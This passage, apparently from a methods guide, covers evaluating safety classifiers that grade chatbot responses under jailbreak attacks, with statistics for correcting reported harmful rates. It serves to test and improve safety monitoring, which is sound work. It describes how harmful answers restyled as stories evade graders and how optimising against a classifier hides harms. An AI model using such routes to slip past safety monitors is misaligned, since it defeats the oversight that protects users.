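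Public benchmarks may overstate how well a classifier handles new prompts, because their contents can end up in training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. Every model did worse on the new prompts, by at least 6.5 points, and one of the top performers fell from 91% to 34%. The new prompts may have been harder, which could also explain the drop, and the study tested the models on prompts, not responses. A team can avoid the problem of leaked test data by writing some of its own test prompts.

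### Changes of style

A new chatbot may give the same harmful help in a different style. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of style using 100 responses, half of them harmful. A language model rewrote each response as a bullet list, a news report or a story. Human labels for the rewritten versions were almost exactly the same as for the originals, so a reliable grader's labels should have been too.

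| Grader | Harmful responses missed, original | Missed, as stories | Total flagged, original | Total flagged, as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 of 50 | 18 of 50 | 55 | 39 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 30 | 17 |
| WildGuard | 1 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 55 | 47 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 54 | 58 |

Judged by the HarmBench classifier, a chatbot that told stories would look much safer (39% harmful) than one that gave the same help in ordinary prose (55%). Bullet lists had little effect, and news style mainly affected the HarmBench classifier. With only 50 harmful responses, a difference of one or two responses is not meaningful, but the differences in the first two rows are too large to dismiss.

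All four graders are decoders, so these effects may be larger or smaller in encoders. Researchers can easily repeat the test on their own classifier by rewriting a hundred labelled responses, as long as people confirm that the rewrites are as harmful as the originals.

*HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) covers response types that ordinary test sets may contain too rarely. It includes harmful, safe, irrelevant and useless answers to each harmful request, and scores nearly 20 graders on ranking the harmful answers higher. The best existing grader scored 0.823 out of 1. Large-model graders tended to overrate useless replies that merely agreed to help, even when the prompt told them not to. Two old measures of word overlap with a sample harmful answer did better than the large models, but they need a sample for every request, which a new evaluation would rarely have.

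### Graders under attack

Jailbreak attacks can change the requests and the style and quality of the responses all at once. Schwinn and colleagues, in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), collected 6,642 human labels for responses from four open-weight models under five attack conditions. They tested four graders, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. The graders' average accuracy was below 60%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

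Changing the threshold would not have helped much, because one grader's AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. The difficulty of grading also depended on the combination of chatbot and attack. When the requests were undisguised, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses and 58% of those from the largest Gemma model. On some requests, the four graders agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong.

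Schwinn and colleagues labelled only responses that another grader, a fine-tuned StrongREJECT model, had already flagged as harmful, so these figures don't mean that the graders are wrong about half of all responses. The flagging removed the plain refusals, which are easy to grade. If a grader is right on 99% of 9,000 plain refusals and 55% of 1,000 flagged responses, its overall accuracy is 94.6%, even though it does little better than chance on the responses that determine the harmful rate.

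The labels also show that the first grader was poor. By the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 (22%) of the 6,642 flagged responses as harmful. (The text swaps the percentages, but its description of the ratings matches the counts.) The comparison included no encoder, and the four graders were built for somewhat different criteria. An encoder trained on one team's labels might do better on that team's attacks, but good scores on ordinary responses would not be evidence that it does.

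### Why searching for flagged responses collects mistakes

Some attacks generate many responses to each request and count a success if the grader flags any of them. Suppose the grader wrongly flags a share f of harmless responses. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n harmless responses is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the false alarm rate f is 1% and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1% for one response, 10% for ten and 63% for a hundred. In practice, false alarms cluster on certain requests, so the chance usually rises more slowly. But a search can make up to 10,000 attempts per request, and then even a very accurate grader will produce many false alarms.

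The problem is worse when the attack uses the grader's score to choose its next attempt, because the search then favours high-scoring text whether or not the score is correct. Schwinn and colleagues followed several attacks from start to finish and found that the responses did not become more harmful by human ratings. However, they had kept only flagged responses, so they could not observe attacks progressing from refusals to harmful answers. In one of their comparisons, an attack that worked by repeated sampling had the highest reported success rate but the lowest once they accounted for false positives.

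Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish two ways of grading repeated attempts. In the first, one grader selects the most promising response and another judges it. In the second, the same grader does both, so a single false alarm among all the attempts counts as a success. The reported success rate therefore can't be lower in the second design than in the first, and will often be higher.

For this reason, Mazeika and colleagues provide two classifiers. Researchers may use the first during a search, but must use only the second for the final score. The two have different base models, and the first was trained on half of the second's data. On the 600 human-labelled responses, the first made 51 errors and the second made 41. They shared 26 of these, about half of the first classifier's errors. Mazeika and colleagues consider the classifiers distinct enough, but if their errors were independent,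 they would have shared only three or four. A separate grader therefore removes only part of the bias, and people still need to read a sample of the final successes.

Selection can also make a chatbot look safer than it is. If developers compare 20 versions and release the one with the fewest flagged responses, they favour versions whose harmful responses the classifier misses. Training a chatbot directly against the classifier's score would have the same effect, but stronger.

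### Signs of drift

Drift is a shift that builds up as developers update their chatbots and users find new prompts. A classifier gives no error message when its accuracy falls. Without new human labels, researchers can only look for changes in its inputs and scores.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, monitored the scores of four classifiers, including a fine-tuned encoder. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with an earlier reference set, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

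D = maxₓ |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)|

Here F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. If 80% of the reference scores are below 0.1 but only 60% of the new ones are, D is at least 0.20. With 100 scores in each group, chance alone produces a D above about 0.19 in 5% of comparisons. A monitor that makes many comparisons needs a higher alarm level. Leong set this level by running the monitor on data with no shift.

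The monitor correctly raised an alarm in 86.8% of the test runs. But the reference prompts were harmless and the new ones mostly harmful, so even a perfect classifier's scores would have changed. False alarms also became 5.4 times as common on mixed traffic until Leong reset the alarm level.

A change in evaluation scores is a reason to read some responses, because the classifier may have become less accurate or the new chatbot may really be more or less safe than the old ones. Unchanged scores don't prove that the classifier is accurate, because it can be confidently wrong about a new kind of harm.

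Researchers can also compare the new responses with the training data. Warning signs of a shift include a different average length, more responses over the input limit, new languages, and fewer of the familiar refusal phrases. More frequent disagreement with a second grader is another sign. If the training data lacked a type of attack, such as requests spread over several turns, it is safer to assume a shift without waiting for a sign.

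### When to relabel

A changed criterion always requires new labels, and switching to a prompted grader may not avoid that work. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 large-model graders new safety definitions and new information about the context. The graders could learn from new information, but they seldom changed their verdicts when it conflicted with the safety standard they already applied. A team that edits its grading prompt therefore needs new human labels to check whether the edit worked.

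If the criterion stays the same, the team can label a small random sample of responses from each new chatbot and set of prompts, and decide beforehand what result would require retraining. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) used a similar rule for WildGuard. Two people labelled 1,200 responses from 15 models, or about 80 per model. If WildGuard's accuracy had been below 75% on any model, a new grader would have relabelled every response.

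No model fell below the limit, so WildGuard stayed in use. Its overall accuracy was 88.0%, but its kappa was only 0.517, well below the predicted 0.8. About four in ten of the responses it flagged on the two sources of adversarial prompts were safe. The rule did not detect this weakness because it used accuracy, which the many easy responses keep high. Limits on precision and recall would have been stricter, but they need enough unsafe responses in each sample. With 80 responses per model, even accuracy has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so a check of this size can detect only large drops.

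When a classifier fails the check, the team can use some of the new labels to retrain it and the rest to test it, as long as no request appears in both parts. The retraining should include the old training data too, or the classifier may get worse on the earlier chatbots. The team also has to choose the threshold again.

Retraining the classifier changes how it grades responses, so rates of harmful responses from before and after are no longer comparable. The team should keep all old responses and regrade them with the new classifier, which takes little time with an encoder.

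## Checking the classifier against human raters

Published checks of safety classifiers vary widely in quality. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used the Longformer that Wang and colleagues had trained on Do-Not-Answer. It had been trained on answers to plain risky questions, but the paper applied it to responses from chatbots under four jailbreak attacks. The paper compared the classifier with human judgement on 50 instances from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and reports an accuracy of 96.7%, compared with 97.8% for GPT-4o.

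Neither percentage is possible with 50 responses, because each response counts for two percentage points. Both are possible with 91 responses, if 88 and 89 were classified correctly. Accuracy also doesn't show how many unsafe responses the classifier missed. In the main experiment, on Llama 2, the classifier's results gave an average attack success rate of about 7% after safety training. If 7% of the 50 responses were unsafe, the check included only three or four unsafe responses, far too few to estimate recall.

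### Drawing and labelling the sample

A fuller check has five steps:

1. Draw responses from the evaluation that the classifier is grading, covering every model and every type of prompt.
2. Hide the classifier's label and the names of the model and the attack, and shuffle the order.
3. Have at least two people label each response separately, using the written criterion.
4. Measure how well they agree, and only then settle their disagreements.
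5. Compare the settled labels with the classifier's, and report recall and false positive rate for each model and prompt type, with intervals.

Raters who can see the classifier's label may defer to it, which would make the classifier seem more accurate than it is. The order of the fourth step matters because discussion among raters removes the disagreements that show how hard the task is.

The October 2026 check of WildGuard in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* followed most of these steps. The two raters, who were both study authors, tested their guide on 100 responses before labelling the 1,200. They used four classes: refusal, harmful compliance, harmless compliance and incoherent. Neither could see the model's name or WildGuard's label. Before settling their 227 disagreements, they had a kappa of 0.77 on whether a response was a refusal and 0.67 on the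 four classes.

The same two people later labelled another 1,200 responses, and one of them used "refusal" much more readily. In 152 cases one rater chose refusal and the other harmless compliance, and the same rater chose refusal in 145 of them. That rater had also registered the study's predictions. Of all 332 disagreements, the final label matched that rater's in 214 and the other's in 102. The two raters had settled these cases without seeing the model or WildGuard's label, but they knew who had given each label. It would be safer to have a third person settle disagreements without knowing who gave which label.

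### Putting an interval on the result

Suppose a classifier and the human reference labels agree on 270 of 300 responses. The observed agreement is 90%, but another sample would give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of responses, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.90 and n = 300, the interval is (0.906 ± 0.035) / 1.013, or about 86% to 93%.

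The more familiar margin, z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives almost the same answer here but fails near 0% and 100%. If a classifier is right on 50 of 50 responses, that margin is zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 93% to 100%.

Recall is usually less certain than accuracy because it uses only the unsafe responses in the sample. Suppose 60 of the 300 responses are unsafe, and the classifier's 30 errors are 15 misses and 15 false alarms.

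| Measure | Count | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 270 of 300 | 90% | 86% to 93% |
| Recall | 45 of 60 | 75% | 63% to 84% |
| False positive rate | 15 of 240 | 6% | 4% to 10% |

If only six of the 300 responses were unsafe and the classifier found five, the confidence interval for recall would run from 44% to 97%. Estimating recall to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 60 unsafe responses. If 5% of responses are unsafe, researchers would have to label 1,200 random responses to find that many, which would take each rater almost nine hours at 26 seconds per response. Estimating recall this precisely for each of ten models would take ten times as long.

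These intervals assume independent responses. If the sample contains many responses to the same requests, researchers can replace n with the effective sample size or use a bootstrap, which redraws requests, along with all their responses, from the sample thousands of times and recalculates the measure each time.

### Kappa when unsafe responses are rare

Kappa can change greatly between two evaluations even if the classifier is equally good in both. The table shows this for a classifier with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate on samples with different shares of unsafe responses.

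| Unsafe responses | Accuracy | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 94% | 0.75 |
| 20% | 92.0% | 80% | 0.75 |
| 5% | 94.3% | 46% | 0.55 |
| 2% | 94.7% | 25% | 0.36 |

In the last row, 1,000 responses would include 20 unsafe ones, of which the classifier flags 16. It also flags 49 of the 980 safe ones, for a total of 65 flags, or 6.5%. The agreement expected by chance is

0.02 × 0.065 + 0.98 × 0.935 = 0.918

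The observed agreement is 0.947, only slightly above the 0.918 expected by chance, so kappa is 0.029 / 0.082, or about 0.36 using unrounded values. Accuracy rises down the table because the share of safe responses rises, and this classifier labels those correctly more often.

Kappa depends partly on the share of unsafe responses, so a kappa of 0.36 on a well-defended chatbot doesn't prove that the classifier is worse there than on a weaker chatbot where it scored 0.75. Recall and the false positive rate are easier to compare across chatbots because that share doesn't directly affect them, but they can still change if one chatbot's responses are harder to judge.

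### Sampling by the classifier's score

With stratified sampling, researchers find more unsafe responses for the same labelling effort. They divide the responses into groups (strata) by classifier score and label a random sample from each. In the following example, the classifier has scored 10,000 responses and flagged those above 0.5.

| Score | Responses | Labelled | Unsafe, by people | Weight | Estimated unsafe |
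|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 8,500 | 100 | 3 | 85 | 255 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 500 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| Above 0.5 | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 10 | 800 |

Each labelled response is weighted by the number of responses in its group divided by the number labelled, so each one in the first group represents 85 responses. The estimated recall is 800 / 1,155, or 69%. Without weights, it would appear to be 80 / 103, or 78%, because the low-scoring group, which contains most of the misses, would be underweighted. The false positive rate would look worse than it is, at 10% instead of 2.3%.

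The large weights make the estimate fragile. If the raters had found two unsafe responses in the first group instead of three, the estimated recall would have been 75%, and with four it would have been 65%. Equal samples are therefore a poor choice in this example. For the most precise estimate of the number of unsafe responses, the number labelled in each group should be proportional to

N√(p(1 − p))

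where N is the size of the group and p is its share of unsafe responses, which researchers can guess from a pilot. Here that means about 210 labels from the first group, 30 from the second and 60 from the third.

The WildGuard check in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* also used a stratified sample. Responses on which WildGuard and a second classifier, Qwen3Guard, disagreed made up 40% of the sample, and WildGuard was right on about 40% of these. Its accuracy on the whole sample was 75.8% unweighted and 88.0% weighted.

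The researchers calculated intervals by bootstrapping responses within each stratum. Many were wide, such as 60% to 95% for one model with an estimated accuracy of 78%. For two of the 15 models, changing one heavily weighted label would have lowered accuracy below 75%, the point at which a new grader was required.

### Errors by model and type of prompt

Two graders with nearly the same accuracy can give very different rates of harmful responses. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) compared six graders on 2,000 responses from four chatbots. Two of the researchers independently labelled every response without knowing which chatbot or attack had produced it. They counted an attack as successful only if the response was both harmful and relevant to the request.

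The published error rates imply that roughly a third of the responses were successful attacks. The last column shows the harmful rate each grader would report if the true rate were exactly one third.

| Grader | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Reported harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 92% | 82% | 4% | 30% |
| Llama 3 70B, new prompt | 91% | 94% | 10% | 38% |
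| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 86% | 8% | 34% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 89% | 87% | 10% | 36% |
| Llama 3 70B, JailbreakBench prompt | 84% | 58% | 3% | 21% |
| Llama Guard | 77% | 48% | 8% | 21% |

The first two graders differ by one point in accuracy and eight points in the harmful rate. Llama 3 70B with the JailbreakBench prompt missed 42% of the successful attacks. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) tested the same grader on their own data, and it missed only 5.5%. Boreiko and colleagues think the model often fails to recognize which kinds of content count as harmful, and their new prompt lists them. The two tests also used different responses and raters, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference.

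This check is much stronger than one with 50 responses, but the 2,000 responses answer only 50 requests. With a within-request correlation of 0.1, they give about as much information as 410 independent responses. The table also pools all four chatbots and all the attacks, so a grader could do badly on one chatbot or attack without the table showing it.

Pooling can also hide differences between topics. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran three graders on chatbot answers to harmful questions, most of them accompanied by Wikipedia articles. Overall, Llama Guard 3 flagged 14% of the answers, ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard 20%. On fraud and scams, however, ShieldGemma flagged 0.2%, while the other two flagged about 15%. On chemical weapons, ShieldGemma flagged 33%, about twice as many as Llama Guard 3. ShieldGemma applied four policies, none specifically about fraud.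 Pairs of graders had kappas between 0.47 and 0.66. Without human labels, these figures can't show which grader was right on each topic, but they show where to collect labels.

WildGuard's accuracy also depended on the type of prompt. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, it was 84% on both sources of jailbreak prompts and 91% to 94% on the other five sources. The researchers then labelled 400 more responses to jailbreak prompts, from 150 models. People judged that the model had complied in 30% of cases, while WildGuard classified 55% as compliant. Its recall was 98%, but its false positive rate was about 37%.

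### Agreement between people as a yardstick

People disagree about some responses, so even a perfect grader won't always match every rater. Researchers therefore compare how often a grader agrees with people to how often people agree with each other. For JailbreakBench, three experts labelled 200 responses to jailbreak prompts and agreed with each other about 95% of the time. Chao and colleagues used the majority vote as the reference label and added 100 harmless examples from XSTest. Llama 3 70B matched the reference label on 90.7% of the 300 examples and GPT-4 on 90.3%, a difference of one example.

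The 95% agreement among experts is only roughly comparable to the graders' scores. It covers the 200 jailbreak responses without the harmless examples, and it compares experts with each other, while the graders' scores compare each grader with a vote.

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) compared human raters with GPT-4 and Llama Guard more directly, on 100 prompts and responses. People agreed with each other 83% of the time, with GPT-4 81% and with Llama Guard 78%. The paper uses these results to justify using the two models in place of human raters.

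If two raters each make independent errors on a share e of responses, they agree on a share (1 − e)² + e², so 83% agreement implies that e is about 0.09. A perfect grader would then agree with either rater only 91% of the time, and a grader that agrees 81% of the time is right about 88% of the time. For the JailbreakBench experts, 95% agreement implies an error rate of about 2.6% each, and their majority vote would be wrong on only 0.2% of responses. These accuracy estimates are too high if the raters share a misunderstanding.

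The evidence from Rainbow Teaming is weaker than it looks. With 100 responses, the interval for 81% agreement runs from 72% to 87%. Raw agreement also depends on the mix of labels. If raters call half of the responses unsafe, 83% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.66. If they call 90% unsafe, chance agreement is 82%, and the same 83% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only 0.06. The second case may well apply to this kind of attack, since GPT-4 judged that more than 90% of the final prompts had succeeded.

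A classifier that agrees with human raters as often as they agree with each other can still misestimate the share of outputs that are harmful, because nearly all of its errors may be in one direction.

### Whose judgement the reference label represents

In most of these checks, two or three researchers decided the reference label. The DICES-350 dataset shows how much more varied opinion can be. It contains 350 conversations about sensitive topics between people and LaMDA, an early Google chatbot. A separate group of 112 crowdworkers, spanning ten combinations of race and gender, judged every conversation. If a rater saw harm, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation or increased polarisation in a conversation, it counted as unsafe for that rater.

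Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, had GPT-4 rate the same conversations. Its two-class ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the share of raters who called each conversation unsafe, higher than 81% of the individual raters achieved. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.51, close to the median rater's. This is strong evidence that GPT-4 could stand in for one typical rater, but weaker evidence that it could replace a panel, because averaging several people's ratings removes much of their individual variation.

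GPT-4's disagreements with the majority also followed a pattern. It labeled 27 conversations safe that most raters considered unsafe. In 17 of these, the user had asked for medical, legal, financial or personal advice and the chatbot had given a seemingly harmless answer. It labeled another 21 conversations unsafe that most raters considered safe. In 15 of those, the chatbot had made a biased statement that raters didn't find harmful, or had failed to object to one by the user. GPT-4 and the raters applied different standards, and they might have disagreed less with a clearer definition of safety.

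A majority vote discards most of this information. If 55 of 112 raters call a conversation unsafe, the vote labels it safe, just as it would if none had. The minority may also share a background. Earlier work on DICES found that White men were more likely than others to call conversations safe, and that Latinx and multiracial raters were more likely to call them unsafe. A vote among mostly White men would therefore tend to produce a lower harmful rate.

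Movva and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-4 agreed more with some groups than with others, because even 112 raters were too few to estimate agreement precisely for each group. Raters within a group often differed from each other as much as raters in general did. When they asked GPT-4 which of two racial groups had found a conversation more unsafe, its answers were no better than chance.

Disagreement among raters can be a sign of an unclear rule, but it is part of the result when the aim is to measure what the public finds unsafe. In either case, researchers should say who the raters were and publish each rater's labels along with the vote.

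### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduced a statistical test of whether a grader is good enough to replace people, which an agreement figure doesn't settle. The test needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 responses. Researchers leave out one rater at a time and compare how well that person and the grader each agree with the remaining raters.

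Suppose three people label 100 responses as safe or unsafe, and the researchers leave out Ana. On 84 responses, the grader and Ana agree equally well with the other two. On six the grader agrees better, and on ten Ana does. The grader is therefore at least as good as Ana on 90% of responses, and Ana is at least as good as the grader on 94%. The test statistic is

t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

Here d is Ana's advantage (0.94 − 0.90 = 0.04), s is the standard deviation of the response-by-response differences (0.40), and n is 100. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of automatic grading. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.

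With ε = 0.2, t is −4.0 and the grader wins against Ana, although she did slightly better. With ε = 0.1, t is −1.5, which is not statistically significant. The researchers repeat this for every rater, correct for the number of comparisons, and accept the grader if it wins against at least half of the raters.

Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six large models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. Results often differed within a dataset. For example, in the dataset on emotional support for queer teenagers, all the models passed on judging sensitivity, but all failed on four of the other nine aspects.

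The basic test works poorly when harms are rare. Suppose five of 100 responses are unsafe and all three raters label everything correctly. A grader that always answers "safe" loses to each rater on five responses and ties on 95. Ana's advantage would be only 0.05, so the grader would win against all three raters even with ε = 0.1. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version for imbalanced labels, which researchers should use for rare harms.

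A successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026), is harder to pass in this way. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each response, replaces one with the grader's, and compares agreement with and without the replacement. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. The grader passes if the test shows that it adds no more than 10% to the disagreement among people. In the example above, people agree perfectly, so the grader may not add any disagreement. The grader that always answers "safe" would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.48 and fail.

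The newer test also works when different people label different responses, as is common with crowdworkers. About 100 responses are often enough, though two-class tasks need more. Omar and colleagues tried 18 large models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 35% of 201 combinations, or 47% with the best prompt for each. On one image dataset with independent correct labels, eight of the nine graders at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

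On DICES-350, alpha among the human raters was 0.20. Replacing one label in three with Gemini 3.7 Flash's lowered it to 0.06, a loss of 0.14 when only 0.08 was permitted, while using Gemma 3 12B's labels raised it to 0.22. Gemini's result is compatible with the earlier finding on GPT-4, both because the models differ and because a grader can rank conversations much as people do and still call far more or fewer of them unsafe.

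Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha among the human raters is at least 0.2, because below 0.1 even random labels can pass. In their simulations, graders that followed the larger of two groups of raters also usually passed, so passing doesn't show that a grader reflects the minority's view. If that view matters, researchers can run the test separately within each group, provided each response has at least three labels from that group.

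Both tests use only the labels, so they work for encoder classifiers, although neither study included one. An encoder could pass by copying the habits of the people who labeled its training data, so the raters in the test should be different people. Researchers also need the classifier's recall and false positive rate to work out how far off its estimate of the harmful rate is, because the tests don't measure that.

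## Correcting a reported rate for the classifier's errors

Researchers who collect human labels to check a classifier can also use them to correct the harmful rate it reports. The correction may be large even when the classifier is very accurate. The RoBERTa model that Yu and colleagues fine-tuned had a recall of 94.1% and a false positive rate of 2.7% on its validation data. Suppose it has the same error rates on 10,000 responses from a well-defended chatbot, of which 200 (2%) are unsafe. It flags 188 of the unsafe responses and 266 of the 9,800 safe ones. The reported rate is 454 / 10,000, or 4.5%, more than twice the true rate, and only 41% of the flagged responses are unsafe.

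If 40% of the responses were unsafe, the same classifier would report 39%, which is almost right.

| True harmful rate | Reported rate | Share of flagged responses that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.7% | 0% |
| 2% | 4.5% | 41% |
| 10% | 11.9% | 79% |
| 31.5% | 31.5% | 94% |
| 40% | 39.3% | 96% |
| 80% | 75.8% | 99% |

The reported rate is too high when unsafe responses are rare and too low when they are common. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the share of unsafe responses at which false positives and misses cancel. This share is the false positive rate divided by the sum of the false positive rate and the miss rate, which here is 2.7 / (2.7 + 5.9), or about 31%. The classifier's rate looked accurate on Yu and colleagues' validation set mainly because about 35% of the responses there were jailbroken, which is close to that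 share.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The share of responses that a classifier flags, q, has two parts: the unsafe responses it catches and the safe ones it flags by mistake. If R is its recall, F its false positive rate and h the true harmful rate, then

q = R h + F (1 − h)

Solving for h gives

h = (q − F) / (R − F)

In the example, the corrected rate is (4.54 − 2.71) / (94.12 − 2.71), or 2.0%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to language model graders. The formula works the same way for encoders because it uses only the labels.

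The result is uncertain because researchers have to estimate q, R and F from samples. Its approximate variance is

Var(h) = [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − h)² F(1 − F)/m₀ + h² R(1 − R)/m₁] / (R − F)²

where n is the number of responses that only the classifier has labelled, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of safe and unsafe responses in the human-labelled sample. With 500 random human labels, the example would have about 490 safe responses and 10 unsafe ones. The 95% margin, 1.96 times the square root of the variance, is then 1.6 percentage points.

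Nearly 90% of that variance comes from uncertainty about the false positive rate. Ten unsafe responses are far too few to estimate recall well, but this has little effect on the corrected rate when only 2% of responses are unsafe, because there are few for the classifier to miss. When 40% are unsafe, recall becomes the largest source of uncertainty. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample first, then using it to decide how many safe and unsafe responses to label.

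Researchers who only need to know whether a harmful rate is below some limit can adjust the limit instead of correcting the rate, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does. With this classifier, a true rate of 5% corresponds to a flagged share of 7.3%, so for a 5% limit they would compare the flagged share with 7.3%, after allowing for uncertainty in the error rates.

### When the correction fails

The formula gives a negative rate whenever the flagged share is below the assumed false positive rate. If the classifier flagged 2.0% of a chatbot's responses, the corrected rate would be −0.8%. This can happen by chance, or because the classifier has a lower false positive rate on this chatbot's responses than it had on the validation data.

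The usual remedy for a negative corrected rate is to replace it with zero. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within authorised limits, does this for a grader that flags too much. It reports the uncorrected figures as its main result and the corrected ones as a secondary check. A corrected rate of zero still needs an interval, because it doesn't show that the chatbot never gives unsafe responses.

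The correction also becomes unstable when recall (R) is close to the false positive rate (F), because the formula divides by R − F. The automatic graders in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) together miss 16.4% of unsafe responses and flag 37.9% of safe ones, so R − F is only 0.457. They would flag 37.9% of a chatbot's responses if none were unsafe, 42.5% if 10% were unsafe and 47.0% if 20% were. An error of one percentage point in the flagged share would change the corrected rate by 2.2 points. The benchmark's documentation warns against treating its absolute rates as precise.

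Error rates taken from other data are more dangerous because the corrected result can look reasonable. Suppose a new chatbot gives unsafe responses 2% of the time and the classifier's false positive rate on it is 6%. The classifier flags 7.8% of the responses. If researchers correct this using the 2.7% false positive rate from the validation data, they get 5.5%, still almost three times the true rate. The false positive rate can be much higher on difficult material, and WildGuard's was about 37% on one set of jailbreak responses.

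Lee and colleagues argue that this correction works even if the share of unsafe responses in the labelled sample differs from the share in the data being measured, as long as recall and the false positive rate are the same in both. In their simulation, the corrected estimate stayed unbiased when 25% to 75% of the labelled sample was positive and the true share was 50%. Researchers can therefore add extra unsafe responses to the sample, but if they use the classifier's scores to find them, they have to weight the labels to get correct error rates. Constant error rates are also much less plausible when the chatbot or the attack changes.

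*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the grader's precision. This removes false alarms but doesn't add back the unsafe responses the grader missed. For Yu and colleagues' classifier, it would give 1.9% when the true rate is 2%, and 37.6% when the true rate is 40%. Precision measured on one chatbot is also a poor estimate for another, because precision depends on how common unsafe responses are.

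### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct the average directly, without estimating recall or the false positive rate:

estimate = average classifier label on all responses + average of (human label − classifier label) on a random labelled sample

Suppose the classifier labels 10,000 responses and flags 454 as unsafe, a rate of 4.54%. People and the classifier both label another 500, drawn at random from the same evaluation. People find 10 unsafe responses. The classifier misses one of these and wrongly flags 13 safe ones. If unsafe counts as 1 and safe as 0, the human labels minus the classifier's labels sum to 1 − 13 = −12. The average difference is −12 / 500, or −2.4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate of the unsafe rate is 4.54% − 2.4%, or about 2.1%.

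The 95% margin is

1.96 √(σ_d²/m + σ_c²/n)

where σ_d² is the variance of the differences, σ_c² is the variance of the classifier's labels, m is 500 and n is 10,000. This gives 1.96 √(0.0274/500 + 0.0433/10,000), or 1.5 points. The 500 human labels alone would give 2.0% with a margin of 1.2 points. In this example, the classifier has made the estimate less precise.

The correction helps much more when unsafe responses are common. At a true rate of 40%, people would find about 200 unsafe responses in the sample. If the classifier missed 12 of these and wrongly flagged 8 others, the estimate would be 39.3% + 0.8% = 40.1%, with a margin of 2.0 points. The human labels alone would give a margin of 4.3 points, and it would take about 2,300 of them to reach 2.0 points.

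The method makes no assumption about the kinds of errors the classifier makes. It works even if the classifier is very bad on fraud and nearly perfect on weapons, because a random sample contains both topics in roughly the right proportions. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a poor classifier makes the interval wider but not invalid. However, the labelled responses must come from the same population as the rest, so a sample from last year's chatbot can't be used to correct the rate for this year's.

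The classifier must also not have been trained on the labels used for the correction, or its errors on them will look too small. A team with few labels can use cross-prediction, which Zrnic and Candès introduced in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). As in confident learning, a classifier trained on the other parts of the labelled data scores each part. They found this gave more precise results than setting aside one fixed part of the labels for training.

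### How much the classifier adds

*PPI++* (2023) improves the method by adding a weight, λ, that determines how much the classifier counts:

estimate = human average + λ × (classifier average on the other responses − classifier average on the labelled sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting λ = 0 uses the human labels alone. Researchers choose the λ that gives the smallest variance, which is about 0.39 in the 2% example. The table compares the 95% margins of error, in percentage points, assuming Yu and colleagues' error rates, 10,000 classifier labels and 500 human labels. The variance formulas come from Lee and colleagues and from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

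| True harmful rate | Human labels alone | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered | Prediction-powered, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | ±1.2 | ±1.6 | ±1.5 | ±1.0 |
| 10% | ±2.6 | ±1.8 | ±1.6 | ±1.5 |
| 40% | ±4.3 | ±2.1 | ±2.0 | ±1.9 |

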